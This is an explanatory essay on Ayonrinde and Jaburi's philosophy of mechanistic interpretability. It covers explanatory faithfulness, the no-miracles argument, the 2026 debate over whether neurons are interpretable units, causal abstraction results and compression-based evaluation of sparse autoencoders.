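# Ayonrinde and Jaburi on What Makes a Good Explanation of a Neural Network

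## What do Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean by calling interpretability a "strange science"?

Mechanistic interpretability (MI) is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by identifying its internal parts and their causal roles. The field exists because nobody designs these networks in detail. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then adjusts the network's millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good. Researchers have to find out afterwards how the resulting network works. They have proposed many explanations of particular networks but have no agreed standard for telling a good explanation from a bad one.

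InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. When it processes a photograph of a car, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before. A neuron is a single unit that computes one of these numbers. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues found that parts of the middle layers respond to windows, wheels and car bodies, although the training labels named only whole objects. A feature is a variable that the network computes with, such as "there is a wheel here", however the activations store it. The components that combine the window, wheel and body features into a car detector form a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behaviour. Since features come without labels, researchers often search for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that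 they train to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, the SAE would turn several hundred numbers about the car into something like "wheel, window, shiny surface".

In May 2025 Kola Ayonrinde of the UK AI Security Institute and Louis Jaburi, an independent researcher, released two papers in a series called *The Strange Science of Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which they look to the philosophy of science for the missing standard. Part I.i, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), came out on 1 May and covers what kind of explanation the field is after. It appeared again in October 2025 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Part I.ii, *Evaluating Explanations*, followed on 2 May and covers what makes one explanation better than another.

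### Experiments on a formal object

Ayonrinde and Jaburi class interpretability as a natural science, like physics and biology, which explain physical phenomena by observation and experiment. Formal sciences, such as algebra and decision theory, instead deduce results about abstract structures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability strange because the objects it studies are both artificial and formal. A neural network is a deterministic mathematical function, so anyone who has the weights can compute its exact output on any input, repeat the run with the same result, and stop partway through to change any number. A physicist with the same access could see and move every particle.

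This access does not explain the network's behaviour. Nobody can tell from a billion weights why the network mistook a van for a bus, or how it will respond to a photograph unlike any in its training data. So researchers, like naturalists, observe the network, guess what some part of it does, intervene on that part, and drop the guess if the intervention does not have the effect they predicted. Unlike physicists, who use mathematics to describe what they observe, they start with the mathematics and need observation to make sense of it. The AI company Anthropic had described much the same problem in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, comparing it to that of neuroscientists, who know that firing neurons must produce thought but do not know how.

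Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the missing knowledge using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing machine. At the computational level, one explains what a pocket calculator computes (sums) and why (people want totals). At the algorithmic level, one explains how it represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them, for instance working through binary digits and carrying. At the implementation level, one describes the transistors.

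A neural network's implementation level consists of matrix multiplications and the hardware that carries them out, and there is essentially nothing left to learn about it. One can always write down the full trace of the arithmetic on a given input, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the straightforward explanation. The trace amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output, but it is useless to a person who wants to know why, because it is as long as the computation itself and leaves out what the network learned. Researchers lack an account at the two upper levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want that account to be short but detailed enough to be "runnable", meaning that one could imagine turning it into working code.

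Networks may be less unusual than the title suggests. A programmer debugging a large system that somebody else wrote also has every line of code and still runs experiments, and number theorists tabulated primes long before they could prove much about them. But a network has no original author to ask. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument also leaves room for theorems. They write that interpretability researchers are not mainly interested in proving things about networks, yet in Part I.ii they single out compact proofs as a promising method. These are short formal proofs of a bound on a network's performance, built from an explanation of how it works. Researchers find the explanation by experiment, then use the proof to test how good it is.

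### Whether the variables are neurons

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that the variables that matter in a network's computation are generally unseen things rather than its neurons or weights. Researchers must posit these variables and then look for them in experiments, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

In May 2025 this was close to the standard view. Anthropic (2023) had argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores each feature as a pattern across many neurons. If that is right, examining neurons one at a time won't reveal the features, and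 separating them requires something like an SAE.

Work in 2026 has challenged this view. It examines the neurons in the MLP blocks of language models, which alternate with the blocks that move information between words. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide, and traced circuits through them directly. In October Cammarata, a co-author of the 2020 study of InceptionV1 who is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the early evidence for superposition was a misreading. Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron as two separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2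 to 4% remained unexplained. On this account, much of what looked like arbitrary mixing is a neuron expanding from one job to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". According to a news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the new reading of the cat-and-car neuron is that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

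Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on one's threshold for "one thing". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are more careful in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model, and its loss (its average error in predicting text) rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish, with 95% accuracy, a passage that makes the neuron fire from random text. They grant that some neurons really are polysemantic.

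For *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts were spread over many neurons, though these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

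Critics of the new picture include Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called Cammarata's work interesting but no significant update to the big picture, according to the same news summary. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) raises a more specific worry, based on applying the switching-off test to 23 open models and allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model handles at each step. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. So each neuron may well have a readable job, while the list of jobs behind a single word becomes too long for anyone to take in. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how both camps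 could be partly right. Linsefors expects superposition-type compression in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs it much more.

The claim that features are generally not neurons now looks too strong for the MLP neurons of language models, and it remains open for the rest of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the piece of the network that carries it, from its content, which is what it stands for. The 2026 results suggest that the vehicle is often a single neuron, but each of these teams still had to guess and test to learn the content, so the "strange science" argument does not depend on features being something other than neurons. The comparison with particle physics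 is weaker, though, because physicists had to infer that electrons exist, while the "John" neuron was visible from the start and only its function was unknown.

### Four conditions on a valid explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as valid, meaning the right kind of explanation for MI, only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. They use a separate notion, explanatory faithfulness, to assess whether the explanation is also true of the network, by comparing its intermediate steps with the network's own. Validity also does not determine which of two rival explanations of the same network to prefer, which is the problem that motivates their project.

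A *model-level* explanation is about the neural network itself rather than the system built around it. A language model is strictly a function from a text to probabilities for the next token. The system people use at least picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the function again, and it may add tools, prompts and further models. An account of how the network comes to give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" is model-level. Reading a chatbot's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, is not, because that text exists only once the system has sampled tokens and fed them back in. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite evidence that such text often misreports how the model reached its answer, but reading it would not be model-level even if it were always accurate.

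They acknowledge that this condition reflects where the field happens to have settled. Researchers could also look for causal mechanisms in whole systems, not just in models. They also concede that only systems act in the world, and that explaining the model alone may not be enough when a system feeds its outputs back into itself or consists of several interacting agents.

An explanation is *ontic* if the things it mentions are real. Suppose someone says a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. Each step causes the next, but the explanation isn't ontic because there is no aether. It would be ontic if it mentioned a draught instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also classify as non-ontic a 2023 account by Vikrant Varma and colleagues of why some networks suddenly begin to generalise, because it relies on a hypothesised "efficiency" of competing circuits. An explanation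 may therefore predict what will happen well without being ontic.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation must give the steps from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made up of tungsten atoms" mentions only real things, but it gives no steps. The law that all metals expand when heated is true and covers the case of a heated rod, but it leaves out how the expansion happens. The causal-mechanistic explanation is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously, their average spacing grows, and the rod lengthens. Correlations fail for a similar reason. Ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks, but neither causes the other. Appeals to purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood", also fail in this way.

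Ayonrinde and Jaburi name *falsifiable* as a condition without discussing it separately, but the car detector can illustrate it. A short experiment could disprove the claim "These components detect wheels, and without them the network will recognise far fewer cars", whereas "This layer handles abstract information" is compatible with almost any result.

The definition excludes several related kinds of research besides chain-of-thought reading. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that concept-based interpretability, which relates a model's behaviour to concepts people already have, fails the causal-mechanistic condition. They say the same of propositional interpretability, which describes a model in terms of something like beliefs and desires. They stress that the definition doesn't rank these kinds of research, and that the excluded work may be useful, including as raw material for MI.

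### Whether a mathematical object has causes

The causal condition is in tension with the premise that networks are formal objects, because formal objects such as numbers do not cause changes in one another. Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has built an argument on this point that applies to any causal account of explanation in machine learning, including Ayonrinde and Jaburi's.

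Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, gives two reasons for denying that machine learning models have causes inside them. First, researchers define and analyse a model as something that approximates a mathematical function, and they want to understand how this function behaves, not the electrical events on a chip that compute it. Second, a model is software, and recent philosophical accounts treat software as an abstract specification, distinct from any machine that runs it. This is why a program can have a bug or a computer can run it wrongly. Buijsman agrees that there are causes in the running computer, but argues that the model is not the computer, so a causal-mechanical account does not apply to the model directly.

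Buijsman replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, meaning that the output would have been different if the input or an internal value had been different. Such statements can look suspicious in mathematics, where 2 + 2 could not have been 5, so Buijsman borrows a theory of "impossible worlds" to make sense of them. Most experiments on networks arguably don't require this theory, because a network with one activation overwritten is just another function, with an output as definite as the original's.

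The change requires almost no revision to the experiments. In the preprint of the chapter, Buijsman takes the four conditions that the philosopher James Woodward set for an intervention to reveal a cause, and removes the word "cause". The intervention must still change the chosen variable, override everything else that would normally set it, affect the output only through that variable, and be independent of other influences on the output. A researcher who overwrites an activation can meet all four conditions more cleanly than most biologists could.

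Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that they mean the running network, which is physical, but that would tie their explanations to the hardware. Two chips of different design can run the same network through quite different physical events, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi want one explanation for both, at the level of the algorithm. They also say that "ontic" explanations consist of real, physical entities, which is hard to square with their description of networks as inherently abstract. The simplest fix, which would change little in their practical advice, is to read "causal" as step-by-step dependence that interventions can test, and "real" as actually playing a part in the computation.

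One difference would remain, because if networks are mathematical objects, some good explanations of them may be mathematical too. Buijsman allows explanations by constraint, which show that a result could not have been otherwise. For example, a network that receives only the sum of the vectors for the words in a sentence cannot tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because addition gives the same total in any order. Tracing the activations step by step would add nothing to that explanation. The explanation works by a general law, like the one about heated metals, so the causal-mechanistic condition as Ayonrinde and Jaburi state it would rule it out. Yet in Part I.ii they list the search for universal principles of neural networks among the most promising directions for the field.

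## When does an explanation match what the network really does?

An explanation can meet all four of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions and still be wrong about the network. For example, the components that someone takes for wheel detectors may respond to any dark circle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first argue that a trained network contains something an explanation can be right about, and then define what being right requires.

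### From generalisation to the ur-explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from generalisation, a network's ability to handle inputs that were not in its training data. A network can generalise only if its training data contain regularities and it has learned some of them. They equate this kind of structure with compressibility, so data have structure if one can state the process behind them in fewer bits than the data take up. A long table of a pendulum's positions has structure because an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce it. A network can memorise a table of random numbers but cannot generalise from it, because the table has no structure to learn.

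The regularities in training data come from the world, so a network that generalises well must have formed internal structure that approximates some of the world's structure. Its outputs depend on this internal structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the network's internal computation is an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract (the Explanatory View Hypothesis). They contrast this with treating the network as an oracle, trusted only for its track record. An investor who gets a stock tip from an oracle knows only how often earlier tips paid off, but if she could follow the computation behind the tip, she would learn whether it was based on the company's business.

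Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal form of this implicit explanation the ur-explanation. It explains a network's behaviour on a set of inputs in terms of the structures the network has learned. They accept that some ur-explanations will be dull, because a network may have memorised its answers or may rely on faulty rules of thumb.

The argument uses "explanation" in two senses. Suppose a network labels a photograph "wolf" because it detects snow in the background. The snow detector explains the label but not why the animal is a wolf. Mechanistic interpretability needs only explanations of the network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want to learn about the world from the network's internal structure, which requires a further argument.

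### Matching the steps as well as the output

An explanation is behaviourally faithful to the degree that it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the degree that it matches the ur-explanation, so its intermediate steps have to be right too. Formally, suppose a network M computes activations x₁, x₂ and so on at successive layers for each input from a distribution D. The explanation E, run as an algorithm, gives its own intermediate values s₁, s₂ and so on. E is explanatorily faithful to M over D to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer i.

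Suppose a network adds three numbers by computing (a + b) + c, with one addition per layer, and a researcher proposes that it computes a + (b + c). The proposal gives the right output on every input, so its behavioural faithfulness is perfect. But for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the network's intermediate value is 3 and the proposal's is 5. This difference matters when someone edits the network. If the researcher overwrites the intermediate value with 10, the network will output 13, while the proposal predicts 11.

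The definition does not specify how close the match must be or how to measure closeness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard this as unavoidable because they think one can interpret a network only at a chosen precision and under a chosen metric, and the right choice depends on what the explanation is for. Guaranteeing that a system is safe, for example, requires a closer match than steering it roughly.

### When activations represent something

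An ur-explanation describes computations over representations, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also need to say when a pattern of activations represents something. They adopt three tests that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies these tests to a worked example of a task that researchers often use in this area. A network receives two pairs of items, such as faces, and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The paper uses the tests to check whether some activations represent the property "the faces in this pair show the same expression".

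The *information* test requires the activations to correlate with the property strongly enough that a small classifier (a probe) could predict the property from them. The *use* test requires the network to rely on this information, so that removing it makes the network worse at the task. The *misrepresentation* test requires that the activations can represent the property incorrectly. A researcher can check this by copying activations from a run with a matching pair into a run with a non-matching pair. If the network then answers as though the pair matched, the activations have misrepresented the pair, and this helps explain the wrong answer.

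*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third test, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success or failure. It also objects that Harding's tests tie representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representations less general. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version, however, the misrepresentation test is useful in experiments. Removing information can hurt a network's performance simply by damaging the network, but if inserting information produces the specific error one predicted, the result is much less likely to be an accident.

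### The no miracles argument

Passing these tests does not show that the activations correspond to anything in the world, or that a researcher has found the ur-explanation. To argue for these two further claims, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. Scientific theories make many accurate predictions about things nobody had observed before, and this success would be a miracle if the theories were far from true. So the best theories are probably approximately true, and the unseen things they mention, such as electrons, are probably real.

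Ayonrinde and Jaburi first treat the trained network as the theory. Networks predict new data extraordinarily well, so their representations and computations probably correspond, at least roughly, to things and laws in the world. They then treat the researcher's explanation as the theory and the network as the world. If an explanation predicts the relevant information in the activations at every layer, and those activations pass Harding's tests, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation. As an example of an explanation that does well layer by layer, they give a 2023 account by Neel Nanda and colleagues of how a small network learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They admit that some other explanations do noticeably worse.

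How much a success of this kind proves depends on how common faithful explanations are. Suppose that a faithful explanation passes the tests 90% of the time and an unfaithful one 10% of the time. If researchers try 1,000 explanations and only 10 are faithful, about 9 faithful and 99 unfaithful ones will pass, so an explanation that passes is still very probably unfaithful. Ignoring how common faithful explanations are is the base-rate fallacy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer to a version of the argument by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that avoids this fallacy by taking into account the success rate of a whole field. If 18% of all explanations passed these tests, about 10% of all explanations would have to be faithful, and about half of those that passed would be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no such success rate for interpretability.

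Applying the argument to networks raises further problems, because a network contains no sentences that could be true and nobody intended its activations to stand for anything. A defender can reply that a map is not a sentence either but can still be accurate. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) argues only that predictive success supports the existence of "quasi-representations", which would be representations if they were also about something. It presents this as more plausible than its authors' earlier argument for full representations. Even the weaker argument is only as strong as no-miracles reasoning is in ordinary science. Kieval's *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that generic deep networks fall short of scientific representation, partly because researchers who use them do not do the interpretive work that ties a scientific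 model to its target.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue directly against inferring how the world works from how a network works. Checking a network's reliability means comparing its predictions with what happens, and checking an explanation's faithfulness means comparing it with the network. Neither comparison tests how the phenomenon itself works, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable network does not establish the phenomenon's mechanism. Oh and Jin apply this argument to circuits as well as to simpler kinds of explanation. They accept that an explanation of a network can suggest a hypothesis about the world, but say that other theory or experiments must support it. Ptolemy's astronomy supports their argument, since it predicted the positions of the planets well for centuries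 using circles on circles that do not exist.

This objection is a bigger problem for the hope of learning scientific discoveries from networks than for explanatory faithfulness. A faithful explanation of a network that had learned Ptolemy's astronomy should include Ptolemy's circles, even though the planets don't move that way. The argument's second application, which infers an explanation's faithfulness from its success, therefore needs its own support.

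Even if the no miracles argument works, it supports only approximate truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want the ur-explanation to be unique, and refer the reader to the appendix containing that argument. But the appendix lists uniqueness among its conclusions without arguing for it separately. An explanation's success could be good evidence that it is roughly right even if several different explanations were equally successful.

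### What the definition lets through

Under the informal definition of explanatory faithfulness, an explanation must match the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the structure the network has learned, but under the formal definition it must match the activations, which are just the numbers the network computes. The straightforward explanation, a full trace of the network's arithmetic, reproduces those numbers exactly, so it gets a perfect score under the formal definition despite explaining almost nothing. Faithfulness therefore cannot be the only measure of an explanation's quality.

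An explanation can also match every activation and still be wrong about what causes what. Suppose that after its first layer a network holds four numbers: the sum a + b, and copies of a, b and c. It then adds the three copies and does not use the stored sum. A researcher proposes that it adds the stored sum to c. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the network and the proposal both have 3, 1, 2 and 3 after the first layer and output 6, and they agree on every other input too. Only an intervention reveals the mistake. If the researcher overwrites the stored sum with 10, the output should be 13 under the proposal, but the network still outputs 6. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the explanation's causal structure to match the network's at each stage, but their formal definition does not enforce this because it only compares activations on data.

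Most explanations that people would want are also too abstract to compare directly with activations. "First add a and b" specifies one number, while a layer of a real network may hold thousands. To score the explanation, a researcher needs a mapping that specifies which activations, in which combination, represent the sum. The definition doesn't limit this mapping, and experiments show that the result depends heavily on it.

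### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to examine nearly every candidate explanation. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR. For example, one combination checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks separately for "only the first" and "only the second". They wanted to find out which method this network used, and where in the network it was.

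Méloux and colleagues first ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, consistently with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit. Next they worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each mapping from values to neurons with interchange interventions, in which a researcher replaces an intermediate value in the network with its value from a run on another input, makes the same replacement in the algorithm, and checks whether the two outputs agree. They found 159 mappings that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

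The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but say anyone who expects the problem to disappear there has to show why.

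Some of these results are weaker evidence against Ayonrinde and Jaburi than others. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A circuit also only had to give the right outputs when run alone, which tests behavioural faithfulness. The interchange results are more troubling because those tests intervene on the network's internal activations.

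Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that the network has a single ur-explanation and that researchers need better tests to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that better tests will always pick out one simple mechanism. Large networks contain redundant pathways, several of which may each be enough to produce the same behaviour. An ur-explanation of such a network could still be unique, but it would have to include all the pathways, so it would be longer and less like the neat algorithm researchers usually look for. When several explanations pass the tests, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose in their second paper to choose between them by their explanatory virtues.

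### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues searched a limited set of mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be mapped perfectly onto any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
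- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem holds because, if every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping can in effect look up which input the network received and compute what the algorithm's variables should be. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

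The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. For the task with two matching or non-matching pairs, Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network and scored each mapping by how often the network and the algorithm agreed under interchange interventions on held-out test data. With linear mappings, which only rotate or reflect the space of activations, the score fell sharply at the third layer for algorithms that compute whether a pair matches. This drop had seemed to show where in the network the relevant variables were. With non-linear mappings, the scores were nearly perfect at every layer, and even a network with random weights scored over 80%.

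They then tested the Pythia language models on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned to do this. Yet non-linear mappings reached 100% on models of every size with random weights.

These results undercut the no miracles argument, which depends on unfaithful explanations failing most of the time. If researchers may use any mapping, an explanation of a network that has learned nothing can pass every test, so passing is no evidence of faithfulness. As a partial safeguard, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same method on a randomised copy of the network and checking whether it produces the same result.

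Some mappings may still be better than others. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. One algorithm, which copies the first item before computing the answer, stayed at around 50% under every kind of mapping, probably because the mappings were not powerful enough. Simpler mappings became sufficient as training went on. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only once training was complete. The complexity of the mapping an explanation needs is therefore informative about the network, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy.

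One option is to allow only the simplest mappings, in which each variable corresponds to particular neurons. The 2026 findings about single-job neurons make this more attractive for parts of language models, but such mappings generally scored worst in Sutter and colleagues' small network.

### Matching components instead of layers

In May 2026 Ayonrinde and four co-authors revised the definition in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026). They keep the distinction between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness but no longer treat layers as the natural units of comparison. They call a network's depth "an implementation choice", because one can often spread a computation over more or fewer layers, and because some circuits run across several layers. A two-step explanation might be correct about a network that takes seven layers to carry out those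 steps, but in a layer-by-layer comparison most of the layers would have no counterpart in the explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide the network into components and diagram how they connect. An explanation assigns a description to each component. It is *compositionally faithful* if one could use each description to reconstruct what its component does. If f is a component's actual function and f* is the function reconstructed from its description, the distance d(f, f*) must be no greater than a tolerance ε for every component. The description "This part computes a mathematical function" is true of every component but fails the test, because nobody could reconstruct the component's function from it.

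The researcher chooses the distance d and can measure it on ordinary inputs or on altered activations. Altering activations can reveal that the network ignores its stored sum. "Adds the stored sum to c" and "adds the three copies" describe the same behaviour on ordinary inputs, but different behaviour once someone overwrites the sum. A researcher who measured d only on ordinary inputs could not tell which description was correct, so compositional faithfulness permits a causal test without requiring one.

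Gauderis and colleagues say that reconstructing every component necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole network. This is true if the reconstructions are exact. If they only have to be accurate within some tolerance, small errors can grow. For example, if one component's output is off by 0.01 and the next component multiplies it by 1,000, the result is off by 10. A researcher would therefore need to check the assembled explanation as well as its parts.

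In response to Sutter and colleagues, they would first search for a simple way to divide up the network and only then extract candidate algorithms from the parts, rather than start with an algorithm and look for a mapping that makes it fit. This makes it harder to build an algorithm into the mapping, though more than one division may still pass. It also doesn't rule out the straightforward explanation, a complete list of the arithmetic, which reconstructs every component perfectly. Gauderis and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as a threshold and prefer the least complex explanation that reaches it. They propose a measure called compositional description length to make the search practical.

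## Is the best explanation the shortest one?

A complete list of a network's arithmetic is perfectly faithful but too long to help anyone, so it is natural to prefer the shortest explanation that is faithful enough. This preference reflects a theory of understanding. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) argues that understanding something means having a short representation of it from which one can generate the information one needs.

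Wilkenfeld's main example is a proof in logic. One of his fellow graduate students memorised a proof so that he could write it out faster in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost. An experienced logician cannot recite the proof but can rebuild it from the rules of the system and the general strategy. On Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter and accurate description.

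Wilkenfeld measures length using the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which adds the bits needed to state a hypothesis to the bits needed to state the data given that hypothesis. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 take a million bits to list, but a single rule and a starting digit reproduce them. If the pattern breaks in three places, we can keep the rule and list the three exceptions, using about 20 bits for each.

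Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept the link between understanding and compression but point out that a zip file is shorter than the original and not obviously easier to understand. They conclude that explanations are the compressions that facilitate understanding, which is circular if understanding is just compression. In response to a similar objection, Wilkenfeld says that the theory is about people, who can rarely store a proof as patterns of symbols the way a computer might, and that the compressions people can use do generally bring understanding. But then which compressions are explanations depends on human minds and can't be settled by counting bits. The problem is worse in interpretability, where a computer often finds the compression and a person has to read it.

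### Sending activations to a friend

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) turned the idea into a way of choosing between SAEs. They treat an SAE as a way to send someone a network's activations on a long text. The sender uses the SAE's encoder to turn each list of activations into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and sends these along with the decoder. The receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activations approximately, by adding up one fixed vector for each active feature. The description length is the total number of bits sent. To compare SAEs, researchers set a maximum acceptable error and pick the SAE that meets it with the fewest bits.

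Researchers usually train SAEs for low error and sparsity, meaning few active features at a time. Taken to the extreme, sparsity favours a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation it might have to describe. Only one feature is ever active, but it takes many bits to say which one. Description length counts this cost too. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the description length is at most about

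DL = L₀(B + log₂ D).

One published SAE for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a dictionary of 25,000 features, about 65 of which are active per token. Identifying each active feature takes 14.6 bits and recording its strength takes 7, so the total is about 1,405 bits per token (65 × 21.6). Sending the layer's 768 raw activations at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

The paper also considers a "one-hot" dictionary, with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, and mistakenly gives its description length as 13,993 bits. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, naming one entry takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits, and the formula adds 7 bits for the strength, for a total of 2,006. When a reader of the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* arrived at 1,999, one of the authors replied that the paper's figure was this number multiplied by 7. With the correction,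 the one-hot code is shorter than the raw activations instead of 2.6 times as long. The SAE's code is still the shortest, but the comparison favors it, because it reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations while the paper treats the other two codes as exact.

None of these figures includes the decoder. It only has to be sent once, so it adds a negligible number of bits per token if the text is long enough. Leaving it out is reasonable for the SAE, whose decoder contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The saving over raw activations exceeds that after about 39,000 tokens. But leaving it out is not reasonable for a one-hot code, because the dictionary can grow with the data. A dictionary with one entry for each activation in a dataset of a billion tokens would need only about 37 bits per token by the formula, far fewer than the SAE, but the decoder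 would be a copy of the dataset. To rule out memorisation, one has to count the decoder or measure the error on new data.

### Features that make sense separately

Brevity alone would favour complicated decoders in which the meaning of each number depends on all the others. These could compress activations further than an SAE does, but nobody could read the result. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require *independent additivity*, which means that the explanation of several features together is approximately the sum of their separate explanations:

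e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

In their example, the features "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to a big blue bouncy ball. If features didn't add up this way, a person would have to learn how they interact, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has over 312 million pairs.

An SAE's decoder is additive because each feature contributes its own vector regardless of the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues infer that one can also understand the effect of changing a single feature without looking at the rest. This does not follow, because the later layers of the network are not additive. If one of them responds only when two features are active together, the effect of switching one on depends on whether the other is active. Word meanings don't always add either, since a fake diamond is not a diamond. *Compressing Graphs*, a later philosophical model of understanding, still links understanding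 to compression but uses a graph to represent what a person understands, so the content includes connections that a list of separately explained features leaves out.

### When to split a feature

Larger SAEs often replace a feature with several narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting. This can be useful, as when a general feature for mathematical terminology splits into separate features for quantifiers and category theory. It can also be wasteful. One SAE learned dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

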